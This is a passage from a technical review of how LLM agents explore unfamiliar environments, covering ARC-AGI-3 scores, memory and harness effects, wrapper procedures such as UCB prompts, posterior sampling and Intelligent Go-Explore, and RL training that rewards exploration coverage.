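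An early guess can save actions if it is good, but it can also lead to false beliefs. LLM agents correctly described 7% to 11% of a game's rules before seeing those rules in action, depending on the agent, compared with 4% for people. The researchers counted 593 wrong conclusions in the LLM agents' 119 games and 15 in the 144 human games. The real gap is probably much smaller, because the models wrote their beliefs down in notes and code while people left many of theirs unspoken. Both groups later corrected about three quarters of these errors.

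People also had less precise ideas about the rules than the LLM agents did. In half of the human games, the player described a rule without its details, for example saying that an enemy follows the player but not how far behind it stays. This happened in 14.3% of the LLM games. The agents often recorded exact figures, such as a downward movement of six pixels. A precise rule lets an agent plan a long sequence of moves without testing each one. Liu and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks should include worlds too complex to model pixel by pixel, where a player would have to rely on rougher descriptions.

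The participants were not typical players, since they had to pass a practice game first and the researchers kept only the games they completed. They were also told to value detailed commentary over speed, so their action counts are a poor guide to how efficiently people play. The share of rules they triggered is more informative. People who finished a game had triggered 98.4% of its main rules, while GPT-6 Astra, in the setup with preserved reasoning, finished all 25 games and triggered 89.7%. It apparently found routes that avoided about a tenth of the rules, which raises its score on this benchmark but would be a disadvantage if a later task depended on those rules.

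## How memory changes exploration

An agent can avoid repeating a failed experiment only if it remembers trying it. Someone who sees an agent open the same wrong door twice can't tell whether it forgot the first attempt or remembered it but still didn't try the other door. A memory failure can therefore look like an exploration failure, but it needs a different remedy. On Park and colleagues' grid map, for example, two models wasted far fewer moves once a program listed the cells they had already visited.

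### What forgetting costs

Suppose a level contains 20 objects, and clicking exactly one of them opens the exit. An agent clicks objects at random but skips any that it remembers clicking. If it remembers every click, it finds the right object after 10.5 clicks on average. If it remembers only its last five clicks, it needs 15.75, and if it remembers none, it needs 20. The agent is equally willing to try new objects in all three cases, so memory accounts for the whole difference. ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring magnifies such differences.

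An agent can also lose its conclusions while keeping its observations. Suppose it works out over ten moves that a shrinking bar shows how many steps remain. If it keeps the record of those moves but not the conclusion, it has to interpret the bar again on the next turn and may reach a different answer. It could then switch theories from move to move without testing any of them properly.

### Forms of memory

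Anything an agent learns during a game has to be kept in its prompt or in a store it can consult. The table compares the main options.

| Form of memory | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | Every observation and action that fits in the prompt | The oldest entries once the prompt is full |
| Running statistics | Counts and averages for each option | The order of events and anything nobody chose to count |
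| Self-written notes | Whatever the model decided to write down | Details that turn out to matter only later |
| Retained reasoning | The model's private reasoning, including its plans | Space in the prompt, which fills up faster |
| Compaction | A summary of the older part of the conversation | The exact details of old observations |
| Files and scripts | Records and programs stored outside the prompt | Nothing stored, but the agent has to look it up |

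Running statistics helped GPT-4 on the five-button bandit, but they are of little use in a game whose screens rarely repeat. Self-written notes are more flexible, and a capable model can fit a lot into them. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an example that ARC Prize published from the game s5i5. In a single line of shorthand, GPT-6 Astra recorded the level, the direction of a central hub, the lengths of the mechanisms and which control carried out each operation. But a model has to decide what to record before it knows what will matter. It may leave out a failed click, for example, and later be about to repeat it.

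### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, even though it had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though its past moves and some brief notes stayed in the conversation. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters (rolling truncation). An ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 screens at a time.

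OpenAI reran the games through its own API with two settings changed. One retained the model's reasoning between actions. The other replaced truncation with compaction, which summarizes older material instead of discarding it. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, Sol finished all six levels.

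The model thought for less time before each action, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and it followed more coherent strategies. Neither setting added instructions to explore or hints about what to try, so the result is good evidence that some of what had looked like poor exploration was poor memory. It doesn't show which setting mattered more, because OpenAI gives a score only for the two together.

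### Notes compared with retained reasoning

ARC Prize ran its own similar comparison in September 2026, using GPT-6 Astra and the semi-private games. It compared the standard harness, where the model has only its own notes, with the Provider Adapter, which uses the model company's tools to preserve reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. Costs in the table are rounded to the nearest $100.

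| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference to the score with the standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter. A plausible explanation is that a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to redo much of it, so it benefits from thinking longer every time, while a model that keeps its reasoning can do the hard part once and build on it. Token use fits this explanation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that on the 167 combinations of game and effort level solved with both harnesses, the adapter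 runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

Constantin also reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". If that setting turns private reasoning off, the adapter had little reasoning to retain, and the high score must have come largely from something else, possibly compaction, which keeps information about early moves available. ARC Prize changed reasoning retention and compaction together, so its comparison can't separate their effects either.

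Astra may have worked out the games even when it had only notes, despite the gap between the harnesses. Because the scoring is squared, an agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score 63%, and one that used 61% more would score 39%. Moderate repetition could therefore produce the standard scores, but so could unfinished levels.

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. *Kepler* (2026), which describes another agent for these games, reports that the agent scored 47.6 on one game and 100 when it reran the game with the same configuration, though the average over all 25 public games varied by only one or two points. Variation of one or two points could explain why high effort beat maximum effort with the adapter, but it can't explain the 36-point gap between the harnesses.

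Newer models show the same pattern. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Better memory therefore helps Google's model as well as OpenAI's. The standard-harness score of OpenAI's best model also rose by almost eight points between September and November, so models may be getting better at working from their own notes.

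### Summaries that help agents learn across trials

A model may not learn from its past observations even when it still has access to them. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2025) compared a task that mainly tests how well a model chooses experiments with one that also requires it to learn over time.

In the first task, Feature World, the agent has to discover a fixed, hidden rule that determines the rewards. When the rule was simple, the best models chose informative actions with near-optimal efficiency. One model also gathered information efficiently in a 3D version, although errors in reading the images held it back.

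The second task was a text version of Alchemy, a game in which potions transform stones according to hidden rules. The effect of an action depends on the current state. The agent plays several trials, so it can use what it learns in one to do better in the next. Models that were recent at the time struggled to improve from trial to trial until the researchers prompted them to summarize their observations at regular intervals. With summaries, some models also relearned the rules after an unexpected change. Gemini 2.5 performed best, followed by Claude 3.7, while GPT-4o and o4-mini struggled most.

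The summaries contained only what the models had already observed, so the prompt gave them no new facts about the game. It made them draw conclusions and write them down for use in later turns. A table of averages helped GPT-4 with bandit problems in a similar way, although a program wrote that table, while the models in Alchemy wrote their own summaries.

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty for such agents is seeking and combining knowledge over time, more than choosing an informative action in the moment. This seems to conflict with the button game of Guiomar and colleagues, where reasoning models were better at using evidence than at choosing what to test. However, an agent may well be limited by its choice of tests in a short game and by its memory in a long one. The button game has four buttons and lasts at most 15 rounds, so an agent has little to keep track of,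 whereas in Alchemy it has to combine results from different trials and states.

### Files, logs and scripts

An agent that stores its findings in files can keep them after the prompt fills up. Frieder's system from the offline ARC-AGI-3 competition stored confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts this way. Nobody trained its weights on the test games, so it learned about each new game only through its prompt and these files.

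A record of rejected guesses stops the agent from using more actions to test the same idea, much as UCB1's count of trials lowers the bonus for an arm already tried. These guesses are easy to leave out of a summary because they seem useless once the agent has moved on. Scripts reduce how much the agent has to reason. For example, once it has written a program that finds a route across the board, it can run the program on the next level instead of working out each route in words.

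The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with these records and no learned exploration policy. The files' contribution to this score is unknown because the system combined them with many other design choices.

*PRO-LONG*, a system that Fox and colleagues built, logs every observation, action and outcome automatically, so the model doesn't have to decide what to record. The agent searches the log with code, which still worked when logs exceeded 100,000 lines, far more than a model could usefully reread on every turn. The agent can look up a detail that seemed unimportant when it happened, but only if it searches for it. According to Faisal, the paper won first place in the paper track of ARC Prize 2026.

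A full log can also replace some exploration. If an agent suspects that blue blocks move only when the player stands still, it can check this against past moves before making new ones. Retrodict, an agent on ARC Prize's community leaderboard, requires any rule it proposes to reproduce the recorded history before it acts on it. It scored 99.9% on the public games for $654. Tycho, which keeps one growing conversation per game and can have a separate program model the game, scored 100% for $2,986. The systems differ in other ways, so the costs are only a rough guide to the value of each form of memory.

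Better memory can also preserve mistakes. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that finished the first level of the game wa30 on the theory that it could push boxes, then failed the second level by relying on the same theory. A new level can change the layout, the objects and the winning condition, so the agent has to decide which of its findings apply to the whole game and which applied only to the last level. An agent with notes it trusts has less reason to investigate again than an agent with no notes, so a wrong rule in memory can cause premature exploitation.

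Recording how well the agent has tested each rule should help, but *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) points out that added descriptions take up prompt space, checks use computation, and exploratory actions lower the efficiency score. A change to the harness can therefore correct the model's next response, or make it check its beliefs more often, without helping it finish more levels.

### Whether the score belongs to the model

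If the same model can score 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, it is unclear which score describes the model. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, its official leaderboard excluded custom harnesses. According to The Decoder, the foundation wanted to measure the model's own intelligence, without the human intelligence that goes into building a system for a particular task.

The foundation's best example came from tests with Duke University. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The model could evidently read the screen and send valid actions, since it did both in the first game. The strategy that people had built into the harness failed to carry over to the second. A developer could therefore raise a model's score on known games without making it better at exploring new ones.

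OpenAI replied that the standard conditions were the artificial ones because they discard the model's reasoning. It trains its models to reason privately and keep that reasoning as the conversation continues. ChatGPT and Codex run them the same way, so ordinary users never use a model whose reasoning is discarded. More broadly, OpenAI argues that every benchmark score measures a model together with its settings, even when the harness seems neutral.

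François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that a company didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. He accepted that models from different companies would then run under different conditions, as long as the settings and costs were clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes the two kinds of score separately and says they measure different things.

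Chollet's distinction is sensible because retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about any game. The people who set the human baseline could also remember their thoughts from one move to the next. OpenAI was not supposed to have seen the games used for Astra's adapter scores, although ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is possible when it sends games to outside companies. The adapter score is the better guide to how well an Astra agent would explore a new environment in normal use.

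The standard harness is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it partly measures how well each model writes notes for itself. That skill matters less if the model normally keeps its reasoning.

Larger harnesses are harder to judge. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% in NVIDIA's harness on the same 25 public games where it scored 13.3% alone and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. That harness adds a memory system, but it also has the model build a working simulation of the game, so the whole gain can't be attributed to memory. NVIDIA (2026) also reports that another of its systems raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Because developers can study the public games while they build and adjust a harness, success on those games doesn't rule out the problem that the Duke harness had. A test on unseen games would be more convincing.

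Many published comparisons mix these conditions. The Decoder reported that Sol had beaten Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. Constantin notes that reports of Astra's launch widely compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though Astra had the adapter and Sol had the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold improvement over Sol in less than two months.

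## Exploration procedures run around the model

An agent that remembers everything it has tried still has to choose what to try next. Several research groups have used an explicit procedure to make part of that choice, without changing the model's weights. Some procedures only add numbers to the prompt, while others control the whole run and call the model for one narrow job at a time.

### UCB's numbers in the prompt

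UCB scores each arm by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average reward. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) had a program calculate both parts and put them in the prompt beside each arm's name. After the model chose an arm, the program updated the numbers. To follow UCB exactly, the model only had to add the two numbers for each arm and pick the highest total.

The tests covered 16 plain bandits with 5 or 20 arms, and two contextual bandits in which the agent recommended one of 10 or 30 movies to a different user each round. The prompt gave the user's age, job and location, and five numbers representing the user's tastes. For the contextual bandits, the program used LinUCB, which fits a linear formula to past ratings and gives a movie a larger bonus if it has been recommended to few similar users.

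The table shows win rates for two sizes of Gemini 1.5. An agent's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other model and method combinations in which it earned significantly more reward.

| Information in the prompt | Flash, plain | Pro, plain | Flash, contextual | Pro, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of past rounds | 27.7% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Average and number of trials for each arm | 34.8% | 60.0% | n/a | n/a |
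| UCB's average and bonus for each arm | 32.2% | 59.6% | 46.4% | 64.3% |
| No LLM: UCB or LinUCB chooses | 90.6% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 96.4% |

On plain bandits, adding UCB's exploration bonus to a simple summary didn't improve performance, and two small Gemma models did worse with UCB's numbers than with the raw list. The bonus made a large difference on contextual bandits, which have no equally simple summary.

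Flash had the numbers but evidently didn't follow the rule. On bandits that paid 1 or 0, it played the best arm in 16.8% of the first 1,000 rounds, compared with 65.0% for UCB. Qwen almost matched UCB when Choi and colleagues gave it finished scores. Their task had only two arms, but the difference suggests that the program should do the addition too. But a program that does the addition could also pick the arm, so the LLM is useful only if it has information that the scores leave out.

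The scores can also be wrong. LinUCB assumes that rewards are roughly linear, and Nie and colleagues constructed their movie ratings to fit that assumption. Linear regression was much less reliable on Harris and Slivkins's bandit with nonlinear rewards.

Nie and colleagues also tried teaching the strategy by example, a method they call algorithm distillation. Putting five recorded UCB runs in the prompt raised Flash's best win rate on plain bandits from 34.8% to 50.2%, but lowered Pro's from 60.0% to 56.4%. On contextual bandits, Pro fell from 64.3% to 25.0%. The researchers suspect that the examples disrupted the larger model's own reasoning. Fine-tuning Flash on such runs worked best, with win rates of 65.6% on plain bandits and 89.3% on contextual ones, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

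### Acting on one guess at a time

Thompson sampling draws one plausible payout rate for each arm and acts as if the draws were true. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning extends this to environments with states by drawing a guess about the whole environment. The classical version needs a probability distribution over environments, which is hard to write down for a task described in words. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, replace the distribution with a written description of what the agent knows and how sure it is. LLM calls with three different prompts then do the work:

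1. The first reads the description and writes one specific guess about the environment.
2. The second chooses actions for a whole episode as if the guess were true.
3. The third reads what happened and revises the description.

One test is a lock with a code of three different digits. After entering each digit, the agent learns whether it is in the right place, belongs elsewhere in the code, or isn't in the code at all. Suppose the code is 5-4-1. The description initially states that all 720 codes are equally likely. In the first call, the model guesses 4-7-1, and in the second it enters those digits. The feedback is that 4 belongs elsewhere, 7 is not in the code and 1 is in the right place. In the third call, the model updates the description to say that the code ends in 4-1 and the first digit is 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 9. Its next guess might be 2-4-1.

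The agent explores because its guesses vary wherever the description leaves something uncertain, although none of the prompts contains an instruction to explore. The guesses stop varying as the description becomes more certain.

With GPT-4o, posterior sampling identified codes in fewer attempts than three other LLM agents, including one that read its past episodes and another, Reflexion, that wrote itself advice after each attempt. It also did best at Wordle, where the agent has six attempts to find a five-letter word. In early attempts, Reflexion often advised itself only to try untested letters, with no plan for which ones. The best of the simpler agents did not significantly outperform posterior sampling with GPT-4o even when it used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

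Posterior sampling failed when an environment involved chance and required long-term planning. In RiverSwim, an agent can collect a tiny reward at one end of a river or swim against the current to a reward 200 times as large, but each upstream stroke succeeds only 35% of the time. With three positions along the river, the method failed on GPT-4o and matched the classical algorithm on o1-mini. With four positions, it failed on o1-mini too. The model chose poor moves even when its guess about the river was accurate, and it still assigned some probability to impossible moves in its descriptions.

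Posterior sampling also depends on the right answer being among the possibilities. In a customer-service task, the agent had 20 turns to ask questions or suggest fixes. GPT-4o wrote the initial list of likely causes and sometimes left out the true one. With these lists, posterior sampling had no clear lead over the simpler agents, though none of them did significantly better. When the researchers made sure the true cause was on the list, posterior sampling did far better than the simpler agents, but an agent in real use couldn't count on having such a list.

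Even perfect posterior sampling would explore inefficiently in some cases, because it only takes actions that could be the best ones. In the lock example, seven codes remain after the first attempt. Posterior sampling would enter them one at a time and need four more attempts on average. An agent willing to enter a code it knows is wrong, such as 2-3-5, could test three digits at once and would need about 2.6 more attempts on average.

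Arumugam and Griffiths therefore built a second agent in which LLM calls estimate how much reward each possible action would lose and how much it would reveal. A program then balances the two. This agent beat posterior sampling on the lock. It also made the right first move in a bandit where one arm pays poorly but its payout reveals which arm is best. Posterior sampling gives an agent no reason to play that arm. But the second agent needs two estimates for every available action, so it requires more computation as the number of actions grows.

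### Returning to promising places

In a large environment, an agent can find a promising room, leave and never get back to it. Go-Explore, an RL method from before LLM agents, prevents this by saving the states it discovers, returning to one of them and exploring from there. It did very well on hard Atari games, but it explored with random actions, and its designers had to write rules for each game about which states to save and revisit.

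*Intelligent Go-Explore* replaces the rules and the random actions with an LLM. Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, divide the work as follows:

1. The model reads a list of saved states and picks the most promising one. The program restores the environment to that state.
2. The model chooses a short series of actions from there. The prompt lists the actions it has already tried in each state.
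3. The model decides which of the new states are interesting enough to save.

They tested it with GPT-4 on the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), BabyAI's grid worlds and TextWorld's text games. On the Game of 24, it solved all 100 problems, while the best ordinary LLM agent solved 83%. In a TextWorld maze with a hidden coin, it was the only agent to succeed, and it usually found the shortest path. It picked rooms with unexplored exits and dropped those it had exhausted, without being told to.

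The researchers also removed one part at a time. The table shows success rates from 100 runs on the Game of 24 and from 25 runs on each of the other tasks.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, placing objects | TextWorld, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Random choice of saved state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Every new state saved | 93% | 64% | 64% |
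| No list of actions already tried | 33% | 72% | 72% |
| Original Go-Explore with a visit-count rule | 38% | 4% | 0% |

In the two larger environments, the model's choice of actions mattered most. On the Game of 24, the most important part was the list of actions already tried, which a simple program can keep.

Part of the advantage comes from being able to restore a saved state. The 250-step budget on BabyAI consisted of bursts of ten exploratory actions, and returning to a saved state used none of it, whereas an ordinary agent has to walk back. Rudakov and colleagues' graph search on ARC-AGI-3 also returned to states with untested actions, but it had to play the moves to reach them. Lu and colleagues suggest showing the model its earlier route when the environment has no restore function, but retracing that route would also use up actions.

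### Sending a cheaper model ahead

Exploring a house takes less reasoning than cooking a meal in it, so a small model might explore well enough for a large model to do the cooking. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *WESE*, with Llama 2 7B as the explorer and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the agent that carried out the task. Both models are now very old, but the design doesn't depend on them.

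The explorer knows the task and takes up to 50 steps in a simulated household. After each step, it records what it saw as short facts of the form "knife, on, countertop". After exploration, the environment resets. A program picks out the facts that connect objects relevant to the task and puts them in the large model's prompt. This filter keeps the prompt short and leaves out details that might confuse the model.

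The table compares this arrangement with the large model alone and with a version in which the large model also explores. ALFWorld has household tasks, and HotPotQA has questions that require several Wikipedia searches. In every row, the large model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Explorer | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | HotPotQA success | HotPotQA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | $152 | 34.2% | $66 |
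| Small model | 72% | $101 | 39.4% | $53 |
| Large model | 75% | $182 | 41.6% | $153 |

The small explorer gave most of the benefit of the large one. It also lowered OpenAI's charges, because the large model needed fewer steps, but that saving doesn't account for the cost of running Llama.

The comparison with the large model alone is not quite even, because the two models together could take up to 100 steps per task, while the large model alone had 50. Some of the improvement may come from the extra steps, and Huang and colleagues didn't test the large model alone with 100. The explorer also has to see enough to be useful, and ten steps were too few for that in the similar Explore-then-Act procedure of Ye and colleagues.

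### Deciding whether another look is worth it

An agent also has to decide when to stop exploring. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives the model an estimate of how likely it is to be right and the cost of checking, then lets the model reason about whether to stop.

In the simplest case, the agent can answer a question immediately or look something up first. A correct answer earns 1 point without a lookup and γ points with one, where γ is less than 1. The agent should look something up if

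γ × p(right after lookup) ≥ p(right now)

For example, suppose γ is 0.5 and a lookup would give the agent a 60% chance of being right. The lookup is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points, so the agent should answer immediately if it is already more than 30% likely to be right.

If the agent can check several times, it also has to consider what it would do after a check fails. Suppose one of several boxes holds a prize worth 1 point. The agent can name a box and finish, or open a box to check it, which multiplies its eventual reward by γ. If q is the probability of the likeliest box, and V is the value of continuing with the remaining boxes once that one turns out to be empty, the agent should name the box without checking if

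q ≥ γ × (q + (1 − q) × V)

If three boxes have probabilities of 0.68, 0.28 and 0.04 and γ is 0.2, naming the first box is worth 0.68 and checking it only 0.19, so the agent should name it. If γ is 0.9, checking is worth 0.87, so the agent should check. Ding and colleagues also give a shorter rule, which is to name a box once its probability exceeds γ, but this can lead to an unnecessary check. At a γ of 0.7, an agent following the rule would check the first box because 0.68 is below γ, even though naming it is worth 0.68 and checking it 0.672.

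Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94% of such games when it had the probabilities and could reason at length. It did so in 20% when it had the probabilities but could not reason at length, and in 23% when it could reason but did not have the probabilities. The 23% result is less informative because the model had no way to know which box was most likely.

In more realistic tasks, researchers first have to obtain the probabilities. Qwen's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues reduced the gap to about 3 points by correcting the confidence with a curve fitted to other questions. In a second task, the agent had to read a data file without knowing its format, and could either test a detail of the format or run its code and see whether it worked. The researchers trained a tiny separate network to guess the format from the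 file's name, so the system learned from examples of the task even though the LLM's weights didn't change.

Average reward rose only slightly on these tasks, from 0.283 to 0.293 on questions and from 0.229 to 0.240 on files. The agent's behavior changed more, with its lookups depending more closely on the penalty for each one. On the files, the plain agent always tested the format before running any code, however small the penalty for running code was.

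Confidently wrong estimates hurt the agent more than uninformative ones. On files, a version of the agent also trained with RL earned 0.269 with the ordinary estimates, 0.251 when the estimates gave all formats equal probability, and 0.203 when they gave a wrong format 95% probability. An agent trained the same way without any estimates earned 0.259, so poor estimates can be worse than having none.

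### What each procedure requires

| Procedure | What it requires | Extra model calls | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB's numbers in the prompt | Options that a program can list and count | None | Situations rarely repeat, or the model ignores the numbers |
| Posterior sampling | Repeated episodes and an accurate written summary | A guess and a revision for each episode | The truth is missing from the summary, or the model plans badly |
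| Intelligent Go-Explore | A way to restore saved states | Choosing states to revisit and judging new ones | Actions can't be undone, or going back is expensive |
| WESE | A fresh start in the same environment | A full run by the cheap explorer | Exploration is too short, or its steps count against the agent |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | Known costs and realistic probabilities | A question about confidence, or a separate predictor | The probabilities are confidently wrong |

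An environment can rule out most of these procedures. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, screens rarely repeat, so visit counts provide little guidance. Every move counts toward the score, including moves that return to an earlier state and moves made by a separate explorer. The agent also has no record of similar games from which to estimate its chance of being right. Posterior sampling fits best because an agent can write down a guess about the rules and act on it. Frieder's system for the offline competition worked similarly.

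### Whether stronger models still benefit

The original tests used models that are now old or small, so they can't show whether today's best models need such help. They show that a model has to be fairly capable before a procedure helps. The Gemma models did worse when given UCB's numbers, and Qwen3-8B could use the probabilities only when it reasoned. On the three-position river, replacing GPT-4o with o1-mini made posterior sampling work, but it had little effect on Reflexion and worsened the performance of the agent that read its past episodes.

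Other results suggest the benefit varies between capable models. On the Game of 24, Intelligent Go-Explore beat the best ordinary agent by 30 percentage points with Llama 3 400B and by 17 with GPT-4. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lead was 6 points and not statistically significant.

The most direct test on recent reasoning models comes from the laboratory-planning experiments of Akke and colleagues. A tool that estimated uncertainty made the models' choices more consistent with their stated intention to explore, but the models still performed worse than UCB and expected improvement, two simple rules that their tools could calculate. Expected improvement picks the candidate expected to beat the current best by the most. In this setting, researchers would have had better results from applying either rule directly than from letting the model decide whether to follow it.

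More general software around a model can also help. *CausalGame* (2026) tested 30 models in games where survival depends on a hidden mechanism. Running the models as agents with extra tools raised the survival rates of three GPT-5.5 configurations by 6.6 to 9.4 points, but the gains varied across models. Agents that survived often did so by trial and error, without identifying the mechanism. The tools did not include an exploration procedure, so the result shows only that strong models can still benefit from the software around them.

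An exploration procedure could add almost nothing to the best ARC-AGI-3 scores, because GPT-6 Astra already came close to 100% with better memory alone. Noisy environments with many options, such as the laboratory datasets, leave more room for improvement.

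## Training models to explore in environments they have not seen

Developers can also try to train the model itself to explore, instead of running a procedure around it. Nie and colleagues improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on bandits by fine-tuning it on recorded UCB runs, and Schmied and colleagues got small Gemma models to try more arms by rewarding them for payouts. But both groups tested their models on the kind of problem they had trained them on. A model that has learned to explore in general should also do better on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

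### Learning from recordings of other learners

Researchers trained other transformers to explore in context before they trained language models to do so. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a separate RL agent on each of many tasks and recorded its whole training history. They then trained a transformer to predict the agent's next action from a stretch of that history covering several episodes. Because the agent improves over time, the transformer can predict its actions well only by learning how an agent improves. A transformer trained only on recordings of experts did poorly, because those recordings don't show an agent learning.

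In one test, the transformer was trained on recordings of UCB on a ten-armed bandit. Rewards were more likely on the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training, and on the even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. The transformer performed better after this change than RL², an earlier method that trains a network to maximize its total reward over several episodes.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to predict the best action in a particular state from recorded interactions with the same task. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer explored new tasks without being trained to explore. When several actions could still be best based on the record, the model spreads probability across them, so choosing actions according to those probabilities leads it to try them, much as Thompson sampling does.

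Both methods need training data that is hard to get. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that Algorithm Distillation can require thousands of trained RL agents, and that the ability to learn in context can fade as training continues. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer needs every training example labeled with the best action. The later methods for LLMs avoid needing such data by scoring runs that the model generates itself.

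### Counting what an agent discovers

To reward exploration directly, researchers need a way to score it. Ye and colleagues introduced Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, the share of discoverable facts about an environment that an agent has found:

coverage = checkpoints reached / all checkpoints

A program generates the checkpoints from the game's internal data. They include places the agent can visit, objects it can use, and actions that work, such as opening a particular drawer. The program marks a place as covered when the agent receives its description, and an action when the agent carries it out successfully. Suppose a bedroom has four places, four objects and two such actions. An agent that visits all four places, finds one object and completes neither action has covered 5 of the 10 checkpoints, or 50%.

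The researchers put each model in three text environments without giving it a task: the household world ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and TextCraft (making items from recipes that the agent has to discover). The model could explore for up to 100 steps and stop at any point. It then wrote a summary of its findings. A separate Qwen3-4B agent received the summary and tried to complete a task. The table gives averages over the three environments.

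| Explorer | Coverage | Change in the second agent's success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RL on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after RL on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Persistence alone doesn't explain the differences. In ScienceWorld, Llama and Claude both used almost all of their 100 steps, but Llama covered 33.7% of the checkpoints and Claude 89.3%.

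### How training on task success narrows exploration

RL that rewarded only task success cut coverage by about ten percentage points in both Qwen models. The trained models often just stopped sooner. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 63.4 steps in ScienceWorld before this training and 7.4 after. In one ALFWorld bedroom, a model trained this way declared itself finished on its first move. It filled its summary with general knowledge about such games and wrote that it still needed to explore.

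This fits the earlier argument that training on known buildings teaches an agent not to read the floor plan. But the measurement may exaggerate the damage, because these models always had a task in training, and some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar prompt without one.

Their behavior during tasks is better evidence. In one run, an agent told to cool a mug eventually found it, but spent its last five steps repeating the command to cool it in the fridge while standing away from the fridge. Among failed runs, the task-trained model had a repeated-action rate of 63.4% and an error-recovery rate of zero.

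### Rewarding coverage

Ye and colleagues then added coverage to the training reward. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method that compares several runs from the same starting point. Each run's reward is converted into an advantage:

advantage = (run's reward − group average) / group's standard deviation

Training makes actions more likely if their run has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. For example, if four exploration runs cover 20%, 30%, 30% and 40% of the checkpoints, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The researchers used five task runs for every exploration run. They rewarded task runs for success and exploration runs for coverage.

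They tested the resulting models in two ways. In direct execution, the agent started on the task immediately. In Explore-then-Act, it first explored without knowing the task, wrote a summary, and then received the task with the summary in its prompt. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average success in the three environments.

| Training | Direct execution | Explore-then-Act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
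| Exploration runs only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Task runs only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. In direct execution, it scored 68.4% after training on tasks alone and 70.9% after training on both tasks and exploration. With the combined training, it scored 73.1% when it explored first.

Ordinary task training therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and exploration training adds a few points. Those points don't all come from exploring better at test time. Training on exploration runs alone doubled Qwen3-4B's success in direct execution, even though the model was never rewarded for finishing a task. It had probably learned how these particular games work, for instance that an agent can carry only one object at a time. The gain from exploring before attempting a task is better evidence that the model learned to explore, because the model trained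 only on tasks had the same chance to explore first and didn't benefit.

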